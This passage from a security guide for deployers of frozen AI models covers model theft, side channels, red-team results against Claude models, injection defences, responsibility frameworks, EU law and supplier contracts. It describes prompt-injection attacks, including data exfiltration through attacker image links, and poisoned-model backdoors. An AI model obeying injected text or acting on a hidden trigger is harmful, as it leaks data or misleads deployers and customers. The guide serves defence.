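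Weight theft is an ordinary break-in, and a thief who gets into the server can take the whole 16-gigabyte weights file at once. The storage protections described earlier help, but the deployer also has to restrict who can read the file and set an alarm for very large transfers out of the network. If the model is hosted, the break-in would happen at the provider, and the deployer might never hear of it.

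Either attack can lead to others. Wang and Luan note that a successful copy can help an attacker recover training data, a finding they trace to 2016, or craft misleading inputs. So a deployer may have a reason to keep its model secret even if it wouldn't lose money when someone copied it.

A frozen model is somewhat easier to copy, because answers collected months apart all come from the same function. A stolen weights file also stays useful for longer, because the thief can practice attacks on an exact copy of the deployed model until the deployer changes the weights.

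### Resource exhaustion and side channels

An attacker can overload a model without making it give wrong answers. Long inputs and outputs take more computation, and an agent can multiply that computation by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. In the standard design for language models, part of the computation grows with the square of the input's length, so an input ten times as long requires a hundred times as much computation for that part.

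The deployer has to cap the length of inputs and outputs and the total spending per user, as well as the number of requests. If a service only limits each user to 60 requests a minute and a normal answer is 500 tokens long, someone who gets 20,000 tokens from every request can use 40 times the normal output without exceeding the limit. For agents, OWASP recommends limiting tool calls, outbound requests and orchestration steps for each agent and session, and stopping the agent cleanly and sending an alert when it reaches a limit. A successful attack on a self-hosted model looks like an outage, but on a model hosted by a provider it may only show up as a large bill.

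A side channel is information that leaks from the way a system runs instead of from the answer it gives. Encryption hides the words of an answer but normally not its length or timing. Many services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so someone watching the network sees packet sizes and timing that depend on the text.

The insurer could leak information this way even with one-word answers. If the possible categories include "routine" and "investigate", the encrypted message for the second is four characters longer, and an observer could tell which claims the insurer suspects. Using codes of the same length for every category would prevent this. For longer answers, the deployer can pad the messages or send the text in larger batches, though this slows the responses somewhat.

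Shared caches can also leak information about customers' prompts. To save time, a service may store its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for later prompts that begin the same way. If customers share a cache, an unusually quick response suggests that someone else recently sent the same beginning. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this leak.

Freezing the weights does not change how much computation an attacker can make the model do. It also has very little effect on side channels, except that it gives an observer more time to learn a stable pattern.

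### Whether a fixed target favours the attacker

Freezing a model arguably makes it less safe, because an attacker can test attacks on a model that never changes and use whatever works against every deployer of the same weights. The provider of a hosted model might notice this testing, but nobody can if the weights are public.

Anthropic's report describes a test in which Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded on 0.3% of attempts and broke 7 of the scenarios at least once. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it against the same model in the same scenarios. This attacker succeeded on 19.47% of attempts and broke 36 scenarios. A deployer relying on the first result would have badly underestimated what a more determined opponent could do.

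Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used for scoring. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment, and repeated failures may give them away. If the model's weights are public, attackers can practise on their own copy without being noticed, but they still don't know everything about the deployment. The fraudster practising at home, for example, still has to guess the insurer's system prompt.

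Frequent updates would not necessarily keep a deployer safe. A new version may well be harder to attack, but attackers can build on their work against earlier models. Gray Swan had trained the weaker attacker on earlier Claude models, but never on Sonnet 5, and it still broke those 7 scenarios on Sonnet 5. In the public competition, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

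A fixed model also helps the deployer, who can test it thoroughly once, keep the results, and add each newly discovered attack to the same set of tests. If an old test starts to fail, the cause must be something other than the weights.

But the set of attacks has to keep growing, because a security score can become outdated even when the model doesn't change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure was 4.8% in Anthropic's September report, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks. The testing arrangements had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole difference.

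The deployer can also improve the software around a frozen model. Anthropic tested probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but on Sonnet 5 only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Even with the probes, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1, compared with 38 without them. Probes like these are useful against an attacker who gets only a few tries, but they offer little protection against one who can make 200.

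In browser tests against Opus 5, attacks worked at least once in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards, and in none with the probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder had earlier reported a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for the same model, and suggested that the problem might be solved. The later results suggest that the filters partly explain that rate, so a deployer who uses the model without them may not get the same result.

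Filters can also change which model answers. In the stronger coding test, a separate cybersecurity filter sent about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to attack, since the filter had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous. The deployer of a hosted model should therefore ask which other models may answer in its place, because pinning a model by name doesn't guarantee that it handles every request.

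A fixed model gives a patient attacker an advantage, which is larger if the weights are public. But the deployer can remove much of this advantage by continuing to change the system around the model.

### Controls that work without retraining

The most reliable controls don't depend on the model's own behaviour. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that spent up to 500 rounds trying to make models disclose information they were supposed to withhold. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The best held for 247 to 277 rounds before collapsing, so a 200-round test would have missed their failure. Output filtering, which checks the answer before anyone sees it, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks.

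A filter works best when the deployer can define a bad output. The insurer's software can reject anything other than a permitted category, which prevents the model from revealing its system prompt, but it can't check whether "routine" is the right category for a particular claim. The insurer still needs the independent checks and restricted permissions described earlier for backdoors, which work equally well when a bad answer comes from evasion or prompt injection.

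Input checks have a similar weakness. OWASP warns that checking for unusual inputs often fails to stop evasion, because the attacker designs the input to look normal. Checking a series of inputs together works better. Dozens of nearly identical submissions from one account, with the confidence score gradually rising, probably mean that someone is searching for an input that fools the model. For images, the deployer can also run the model on the original and a slightly blurred or compressed copy, and investigate when the answers differ, since an attacker's finely tuned change may not survive blurring or compression.

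Rate limits slow an attacker's search for an input that works. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in 100 minutes, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the service controls who can open an account. Rate limits do nothing against an attacker who practises on a copy of the model or needs only one attempt.

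The deployer can also reveal less of the model's output. Rounding or removing confidence scores makes evasion, membership inference and copying harder, though OWASP notes that attackers can still estimate confidence by watching when the label changes. The insurer has no reason to show claimants the model's output. If claimants learn only whether the insurer paid, and learn it several weeks later, they have to file a real claim for each experiment.

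Other controls change the weights, so a deployer can't add them to a frozen model:

- Adversarial training adds misleading inputs with the correct answers to the training data. OWASP says that it is expensive and may not protect against new kinds of attack.
- Robust distillation trains a second model to imitate the first one's softened outputs, in the hope that small changes to the input will matter less. OWASP reports doubts about how well this works.
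- Private training limits how much any one record can influence the weights and adds random noise, which makes memorisation less likely. It can't remove records from a model that has already memorised them.

The deployer can ask the provider whether it used any of these methods and how it tested the result, or choose a different model.

### When each threat applies

| Threat | It applies when | It matters little when |
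|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Someone who can influence an input would gain from a wrong answer | Only trusted equipment or staff supply the inputs, or nobody acts on the answers |
| Prompt injection | A language model reads text that an outsider can write, and its answers or actions affect other people or reveal secrets | The model accepts only numbers, or attackers can affect only what they see themselves |
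| Training data extraction | The provider trained on confidential text and the service returns free text | The training data is already public (though copyright and privacy law may still apply) |
| Membership inference | Being in the training data reveals something private | Everyone already knows whose records the data contains |
| Model extraction and weight theft | The model is valuable because it is secret, or secrecy makes other attacks harder | Anyone can download the same weights, and the deployer has added no private adapter |
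| Resource exhaustion | Outsiders can make the system do work, or an agent can keep itself busy | Trusted staff run fixed batches with a cap on cost |
| Side channels | Someone can observe the traffic or share a cache, and its size or timing depends on a secret | The system sends fixed-length answers on a fixed schedule and shares no cache or hardware |

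## Who is responsible for upstream risks: model provider or deployer

Suppose someone discovers that a gang has been using the trigger in the insurer's model for a year. Only the developer that trained the model could have kept the poisoned data out, but that doesn't settle whether a law or contract required it to try. It also doesn't settle whether anyone owes the insurer compensation, and without that the insurer won't recover the money it has lost.

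"Responsibility" for an upstream threat can mean being able to prevent it, having a duty to act or bearing the loss, and this causes misunderstandings. A vendor may say that it is responsible for secure training, meaning that its engineers do the work, and the customer may hear a promise to cover losses. For each upstream threat, an assessment should record separately who is responsible in each sense, because they will often be different parties.

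The deployer usually bears the loss first, because its customers have no dealings with the model's developer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had contradicted its bereavement policy.

### OWASP's distinction between responsible and accountable

OWASP writes that the supplier of a ready-made model is "responsible, but not accountable per se" when the training data contains unwanted material, such as poisoned, confidential or copyrighted data. It advises deployers to check the licences, warranties and contracts, or accept the risk.

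OWASP also says that "Supplier boundaries do not remove accountability". Elsewhere it describes accountability as being able to demonstrate the measures taken and how the organisation arrived at them. Taken together, this most naturally means that the supplier keeps the training data clean and the deployer has to be able to show why it relied on the supplier's work. Whether the supplier also has to pay when that work fails depends on the law and the contract.

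The entry "the developer handles poisoning" is therefore incomplete unless the insurer also records what the developer does, how the insurer knows this, and what the insurer will do if the developer has failed.

### Three published schemes compared

Google's *Risks*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), lists 15 risks and who can mitigate each. It divides organisations into model creators, who train or develop models, and model consumers, who build products with them. The *AI Controls Matrix* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has more roles, including model providers, application providers, customers and "orchestrated service providers", which run platforms for integrating models. In June 2026, the group published *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*. CoSAI's framework, from May, divides a system into five layers and is meant to give each component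 exactly one accountable party.

| Threat | Google | Cloud Security Alliance | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Model creators only | All actors | The model provider governs training data, but a customer that runs an open model on rented infrastructure has full accountability |
| File integrity | Creators for tampering with the model's source; creators and consumers for tampering during deployment | Model, platform and application providers compare hashes; cloud providers also check signatures | The model provider signs; whoever serves the model checks it at loading and while it runs |
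| Prompt injection | Creators and consumers | Model and application providers analyse attacks; all actors plan for incidents | Four parties, each for its own part |
| Data leakage | Creators and consumers | All actors protect privacy in training data | The model provider protects training data; the deploying organisation classifies its own data; the application developer limits access |

The schemes disagree most about data poisoning, largely because they define responsibility differently. Google bases it on who can apply the controls that reduce a risk, and its main control for data poisoning is cleaning the training data, which only a model's creator can do. CoSAI defines responsibility as accountability for the result.

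Google's scheme still gives deployers some responsibility for poisoning. It makes consumers solely responsible for "rogue actions", meaning unintended actions by an agent, and names poisoning as one possible cause. The deployer is therefore responsible for the permissions and output checks that limit the damage from a backdoor. Google also assigns secure tooling, one of its controls against data poisoning, to consumers that store models. A deployer that fine-tunes a model becomes a creator.

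Under the Cloud Security Alliance's control DSP-21, all actors should prevent and detect data poisoning, but a firm that has never seen the training data cannot carry out several of the measures, such as monitoring that data's statistics. The insurer can do the rest: check the model's signature, periodically compare outputs with expected results, and promptly report odd behaviour to the provider.

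Another of its controls, MDS-12, fits the insurer better. It calls for a process to evaluate the risks of open models and review them periodically. The Cloud Security Alliance assigns this control to platform providers, application providers and customers, and marks it "Not Applicable" for model providers. So anyone who applies the matrix to a downloaded model has to evaluate the model's risks, whatever the developer did before release.

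CoSAI's rule of one accountable party is attractive because it stops two teams from each assuming that the other is handling a threat. It is harder to follow than it looks. CoSAI takes the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer chatbot expose personal data from a database:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for isolating customers from one another.
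- The application developer answers for input checks and for limits on what the chatbot can reach.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and responding to the incident.

Each party has a distinct job, but in a separate table CoSAI marks the documents that a system retrieves as "Shared" when the customer builds on a managed platform. The insurer runs its own server, so it is closest to CoSAI's most customer-managed arrangement. There the customer has "Full accountability for training data governance and model behavior", although it had no influence over the training. This makes sense only if accountability means answering for the decision to use the model.

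None of the schemes assigns financial liability. CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to law, contracts and governance policy, and tells organisations to cover both in their vendor agreements.

### Who counts as a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its security requirements to high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or for pricing life and health insurance. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

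The Act's wording on model poisoning fits frozen models badly, because it refers to manipulated "pre-trained components used in training". The insurer uses its pre-trained component without doing any training. This probably matters little, because Article 15 also covers "model flaws" and requires the whole system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its outputs.

These duties fall on the system's provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. This is different from the meaning of "model provider" here. An insurer that builds claims software around a downloaded model for its own use is therefore both the provider and the deployer of that system. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and has other duties.

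So a firm with a high-risk system can have a legal duty to deal with poisoning in weights that somebody else trained. The insurer's system probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but the insurer sorts claims for repairs. It should record that reasoning, because the answer could change if it moves into health cover.

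A firm that buys a finished system starts out as a deployer only. Article 25 turns it into the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

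The last of these requires no change to the weights. If the insurer bought a general document assistant and began using it to price individual health policies, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would still have to cooperate and supply the necessary information unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

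Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It isn't obvious how a developer whose model anyone can download would sign such an agreement with every user.

A firm that remains only a deployer has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data suits the system's purpose. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires it to investigate how the model was trained.

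### What the developer of a general-purpose model owes

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and give information to firms that build on the model. The information for those firms includes the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned it. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

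If the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights are public, the provider doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The copyright policy and the public summary are still compulsory. The insurer may learn from the summary which kinds of source the developer used, but won't learn who could have tampered with them.

Article 55 adds a duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, but only for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate for language models is

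training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 floating-point operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold, so its developer would normally have no duty under Article 55.

If the insurer downloads an open model of that size, the AI Act requires the model's developer to do very little about poisoning. Firms that use larger or closed models have the best legal claim to information, and they are also more likely to have a contract.

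### Dates that apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Articles 15, 25 and 26 are in the part of the Act that it affects.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the amendment doesn't suspend or defer the duties of general-purpose model providers. A supplier that says the EU has delayed "the AI Act" is therefore wrong about the documentation that Article 53 requires.

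| Date | What applies from then | Relevance to upstream risks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Prohibited practices; AI literacy for providers and deployers | Staff need enough knowledge to use the system sensibly |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | Documentation, with the open-source exemption |
| December 2, 2026 | New prohibitions; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 | None |
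| August 2, 2027 | End of the transition period for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Documentation for older models |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | Articles 15, 25 and 26 |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | The same articles, for products such as medical devices |

The December 2026 entries come from AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. Once the Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it will count as meeting the duties it covers unless someone shows otherwise. A certificate of compliance with Article 15 would be hard to take seriously before a standard for it is listed.

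Even full compliance would leave gaps. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* warns that many of these rules concern harm to individuals and society, and that the AI Act doesn't protect company secrets, for example. The insurer's rules for spotting fraud are company secrets, so the Act wouldn't protect them.

### Product liability

The AI Act regulates conduct. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation for certain kinds of harm. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules.

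The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They also consider whether the product met relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that a hacker helped cause the harm.

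Suppose a company builds a diagnostic device around a poisoned model, and the device injures a patient. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, the patient can claim against the device maker, and possibly also against the model's developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. No contract between the two companies can remove the patient's rights. But the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so if the model falls under that exclusion, the patient might be able to sue only the device maker. Courts have yet to decide when a company's free release of model weights counts as commercial.

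The directive would not help the insurer recover its losses from fraud. Only natural persons can seek compensation under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Money paid out on false insurance claims is a purely financial loss to a business, so the insurer would need a contract or a claim under national law to recover any of it.

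### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on which ETSI based EN 304 223, specifies which role each provision applies to. It defines a developer as a firm that creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator as one that embeds or deploys it in its own infrastructure, though a firm can be both.

One provision applies directly to downloaded models. A system operator that adopts a poorly documented or poorly secured model must assess the risks, add controls that compensate for the weakness, and be able to justify the choice in writing, for instance because no other supplier existed. Under the code, developers and operators should also rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use.

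This rule is sensible and stricter than anything the AI Act currently requires of the insurer. A voluntary code becomes binding if a contract refers to it. A deployer with enough bargaining power can therefore require its supplier to follow EN 304 223, as long as the contract lists the provisions and the evidence for each.

### From a threat to a supplier requirement

Since the law settles so little, most deployers have to make their own arrangements. OWASP's steps come to roughly this:

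1. Give every threat an owner inside the deployer, including the threats that only a supplier can prevent. The insurer's owner for poisoned training data can't stop the poisoning, but can decide whether the evidence is good enough and whether to keep using the model.
2. For each threat, list the controls that the deployer can apply itself.
3. Turn every remaining control into a requirement for a particular supplier. If one company trained the model and another hosts it, each needs its own list.
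4. Name the evidence that would show the supplier meets the requirement.
5. Check the evidence, and check it again when the model or the supplier's arrangements change.
6. If the evidence is missing or weak, accept the risk, reduce it by other means, or avoid the supplier.

The fourth step is probably the one that firms most often do badly. A useful requirement names a document, the model version it must describe, and the date by which the supplier must deliver it. A requirement such as "The supplier shall follow industry best practice" is too vague to check.

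CoSAI suggests the minimum that each type of vendor should provide. It asks model providers for a model card (a summary of the model's origin, intended use and test results), documentation of the training data, bias evaluations, results from simulated attacks, and a software bill of materials. It asks cloud or platform providers for a SOC 2 Type II report (an outside auditor's account of whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months), a summary of penetration tests, and commitments on incident response.

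This is a reasonable start, but a vendor could supply every item and still have a poisoned model. The table adds what each kind of evidence does not rule out.

| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the training data | Sources and collection dates; who could change the data; how the provider screened it | Poison that passed the screening |
| Test the finished model | Report on backdoor and attack tests for the exact version supplied, after all training | Triggers that the tests couldn't find |
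| Deliver the right files | Signature, list of hashes and the expected signer | Anything wrong before signing |
| Secure the hosting | SOC 2 Type II report, including its scope | Training systems, if the report covers only the hosting service |
| Keep the model fixed | Version identifier, notice period for changes and retirement date | Whether a hosted model really stayed the same |
| Report problems | Deadline and named contact for incident notices | Problems that the provider hasn't found |

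It is easy to overlook the scope of an audit report. A company can truthfully present a clean SOC 2 report for its API even if the auditor never examined the systems that held the training data. Test reports have the same weakness if they cover an older version of the model.

The notice clause matters especially to deployers of frozen models. If a provider learns in 2028 that someone poisoned a model in 2025, it may fix only the next version, while a deployer is still running the old one. The contract should require the provider to tell customers about poisoning in versions they still use, and to share the trigger if it knows it. Deployers of free downloads get no such promise, so they have to follow the developer's announcements themselves.

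OWASP suggests contracts can also cover the origin of the data, security practices, and liability for compromised or misrepresented models. The value of a liability clause depends on its limit. Suppose the insurer pays €60,000 a year for a hosted model and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a backdoor costs the insurer €2 million, it can recover at most 3% of that.

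When evidence is missing, the choice between accepting, reducing and avoiding the risk should depend on what the model can do. The insurer can reasonably accept weak evidence about training for a model that only sorts small claims, since staff check a sample and the software can't pay anyone. The same evidence would be far too weak for an agent that approves payments. OWASP also lists transferring the risk, for instance by buying insurance, but the policy would need to explicitly cover losses from a manipulated model.

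### What providers leave out

OWASP concedes that providers "are typically not very open about their security countermeasures", which can make it hard to gain enough assurance. It hopes that regulation will improve this. The AI Act helps a little. Its list of information for firms that build on a model covers where the training data came from and how it was cleaned, but not who had access to the data or whether anyone tested for backdoors.

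Providers' one respectable reason for withholding details is that an attacker who knows exactly how a filter works can write poisoned data that passes it. That justifies keeping the filter's settings from the public, but hardly justifies refusing to tell a paying customer whether the provider tested the final model. An independent auditor could examine the details under a confidentiality agreement and report the conclusion. OWASP lists cooperation with audits among the things to check before choosing a supplier.

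A small deployer may be unable to demand an audit, but it can still ask the provider a few questions whose answers reveal little to an attacker. After the provider chose its web sources, how long did outsiders have to alter the pages before it made its final copy? Did anyone test the model after the last stage of training? Has the provider ever told customers about a problem with an older version? Plain answers to these questions are better evidence than a long document about the provider's commitment to trust.

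OWASP also warns that supply chain controls depend on records that may be false or incomplete, and that deciding whether to trust a supplier often means judging probabilities. The deployer should note who made each statement in those records and whether anyone outside the supplier checked it.

### Open-weight licences and warranties

A firm that downloads an open-weight model often has no contract with the developer except the licence. Many of these models use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. Under it, the developer provides the model "as is", without warranties, and the user is "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". The licence also excludes most liability for damages unless the law or a written agreement requires otherwise.

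For upstream risks, this means that nobody has promised the insurer that the model is free of poisoning, or promised to tell the insurer about problems. The insurer will probably have to bear any losses itself. This is true even if the model files have a valid signature, because the company that signed them has still promised nothing about them.

An open model can still be as good a choice as a closed one, because the insurer can scan the weights, check every file and keep the same version for as long as it likes. A customer of a closed, hosted model can do none of these. A closed model may come with a warranty, but the insurer would have to trust the provider on nearly everything the warranty covers, and its protection would depend on the limits in the warranty's terms.

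A deployer that wants an open model with a warranty or an indemnity (a promise to cover losses) can look for a third company that offers one. The Apache licence allows anyone who redistributes the licensed work to sell support, a warranty or an indemnity on their own behalf. The deployer should check whether the offer covers poisoning in the original weights, because a vendor may well limit it to its own software and to copyright claims.

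### When the provider may be the threat

All these requirements depend on the supplier wanting the model to be safe. A malicious supplier can fill in a model card, sign its files correctly and pass an audit of its offices.

Deployers also have to decide how much weight to give the mere possibility of interference. A dispute between the US government and Anthropic was partly about this. Anthropic sought assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

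*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority in the appeals case accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That ruling didn't cancel the separate designation in the appeals case, which still stood in mid-November.

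Legal questions aside, both positions have some merit. A military customer may have good reason to reject even a small chance that a supplier could change or restrict a system during a conflict. But every provider can influence the models it trains, so if that ability were enough to rule out a supplier, no deployer could use anyone else's model. The label also becomes less informative to everyone else if a government can apply it to a supplier it is in a dispute with.

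It is more useful for an ordinary deployer to ask what kind of influence it fears from the provider. The provider may openly forbid certain uses, which the deployer can find in the terms before signing. It may withdraw or change a hosted service, in which case the deployer needs a tested alternative. It may also have hidden something in the weights, which calls for independent tests and tight permissions.

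Freezing a self-hosted model helps with only some of these risks. Once the insurer has its own copy and has blocked automatic updates, the developer can no longer alter the model's weights or switch it off remotely. The insurer still depends on what the developer did before the download and is still bound by the licence terms.

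## Three worked assessments

The same procedure will give different answers for systems that differ from the insurer's. The three deployments below and all their numbers are invented. Each uses a model that someone else trained and has passed the checks for hidden learning.

### The facts that decide each case

A furniture retailer answers customers on its website using a language model that an outside provider trains and runs. Before each answer, the retailer's software retrieves passages from help pages, which twelve employees can edit, and from past support emails, which contain whatever customers wrote. Anyone who visits the website can ask a question. The model can't trigger any action, but its answer appears in the customer's browser as formatted text, which can include links and images.

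A wholesaler runs an open-weight model on its own server as an agent for the purchasing department. The model's developer trained it. The agent looks up orders, reads suppliers' emails and keeps notes for later sessions. Only employees can give it tasks, but a fifth of the tasks include text from outsiders, mostly emails and invoices. The agent can change a supplier's bank details, pay invoices and send email.

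A car-parts factory uses a camera to inspect metal castings for cracks. The camera's maker trained the image classifier inside it, and the factory runs the camera without a network connection. The classifier receives no context data, only images of the castings on the belt, which all come from one outside foundry. When it detects a crack, a mechanical arm pushes the casting off the belt. The factory pays the foundry for each casting that passes. The maker trained the classifier on photographs of castings that the same foundry supplied.

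| Threat | Retailer's hosted assistant | Wholesaler's agent | Factory's camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | Applies. The provider screens its data and tests the model; the retailer checks a sample of answers. Evidence: backdoor tests of the pinned version | Applies. The developer screens its data; the wholesaler scans the weights and limits the agent's permissions. Evidence: scan results for the recorded hash; payment system settings | Applies. The maker traces its training images; the factory re-inspects castings by hand. Evidence: who supplied and labelled the castings; re-inspection results |
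| Fake or altered model files | Applies. The provider acts. Evidence: an audit report that covers the model servers | Applies. The wholesaler acts. Evidence: the expected developer's signature; a hash check at every load; a template comparison | Applies. The maker signs updates; the factory controls who installs them. Evidence: signature check; installation log |
| Poisoned documents, memory or system prompt | Applies. The retailer acts. Evidence: a list of who can write to the index; a deletion test | Applies. The wholesaler acts. Evidence: rules on what the agent may save; a log of memory reads and writes | Does not apply, because the classifier receives only an image. The factory confirms this. Evidence: the maker's data-flow diagram |
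| Prompt injection | Applies. The provider trains the model to resist; the retailer restricts the output. Evidence: tests of the whole assistant | Applies, with the most serious consequences. The wholesaler acts. Evidence: a test in which the payment system refuses a forbidden payment | Does not apply, because the classifier follows no instructions. The factory confirms this. Evidence: the model type in the maker's documentation |
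| Evasion | Matters little, because nobody acts on a classification. The retailer records this. Evidence: a description of the use | Applies when the agent judges whether an invoice is genuine. The wholesaler acts. Evidence: ordinary software matches invoices to orders | Applies. The maker and the factory act. Evidence: tests on altered castings; re-inspection results |
| Leaks of training data | Applies. The provider acts. Evidence: memorisation tests of the pinned version | Applies if the developer trained on private text. The wholesaler filters what the agent sends out. Evidence: the developer's data summary; filter tests | Matters little, because the output is only "pass" or "reject". The factory records this. Evidence: the output specification |
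| Leaks of inputs or context data | Applies. The provider limits storage; the retailer limits retrieval. Evidence: retention terms for this account; a test with two customers' accounts | Applies. The wholesaler acts. Evidence: a list of addresses the agent may email; network rules | Matters little, because images stay on the device. The factory acts. Evidence: a network and storage check |
| Copying or theft of the model | Matters little to the retailer. The provider acts. Evidence: a record that the retailer added no private weights | Does not apply, because the weights are public. The wholesaler confirms this. Evidence: the download page; a record that there is no private adapter | Applies, because a copy would let the foundry practise. The maker and the factory act. Evidence: encrypted storage; a register of devices |
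| Resource exhaustion | Applies. The provider and the retailer set limits. Evidence: a load test; a spending cap | Applies. The wholesaler acts. Evidence: a test of the limit on steps per task | Matters little, because the belt sets the pace. The factory acts. Evidence: a test at full speed |
| Harmful code or links in the output | Applies. The retailer acts. Evidence: a test in which the web page blocks scripts and outside images | Applies when another system displays or runs the output. The wholesaler acts. Evidence: tests of those systems | Does not apply, because the classifier writes no text. The factory confirms this. Evidence: the output specification |

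### Why the answers differ

Poisoning applies in every column, although none of the three firms trains anything. The camera is the only system where a known outsider with something to gain had access both before and after training, even though it looks like the safest of the three because it has no network connection and reads no text. The foundry supplied the castings for the training photographs and supplies every casting the camera now inspects. In principle, the foundry could have taught the classifier to treat a mark on the metal as a sign of a sound casting.

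The factory can reasonably rate this as unlikely. The maker's own staff labelled the photographs, so the foundry had no simple way to get cracked castings labelled as sound. OWASP's likelihood factors include motive, opportunity, the number of possible attackers and the risk of getting caught. Here the foundry is the one obvious suspect, and it would probably lose its contract if caught. Re-inspecting some accepted castings by hand is a good control because it can find cracks the camera missed, whatever the reason.

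In *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), the system's owner answers a questionnaire about one attacker at a time. This suits the factory, because the foundry and a dishonest employee have different kinds of access. The method multiplies the scores for the conditions an attack needs, so one zero removes the attack from the list, however much damage it could do. If the factory enters zero for the foundry's control of the training data because the factory trains nothing itself, it wrongly removes poisoning from the list.

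*FRAME* would correctly give a zero to evasion attacks that need the model's weights or confidence scores, because the foundry learns only which castings passed. That holds only while the foundry has no copy of the model, so theft matters even to a factory that has no secrets of its own in the camera. The foundry can still try physical changes to the castings, and it has a reason to. The likelihood is lower, because physical attacks succeeded less often than digital ones in the research that Shapira and colleagues collected.

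Prompt injection doesn't apply to the camera, and its consequences differ between the other two systems. OWASP says an attacker can steal data this way only if three conditions hold: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and the system can send data out. The wholesaler's agent meets all three. The retailer's assistant triggers no actions, but it can still send data out through images. If an answer contains an image from an attacker's server, the image's address can contain private data, and the customer's browser sends that address when it loads the image. Blocking outside images prevents this, and the retailer can test the block in an afternoon.

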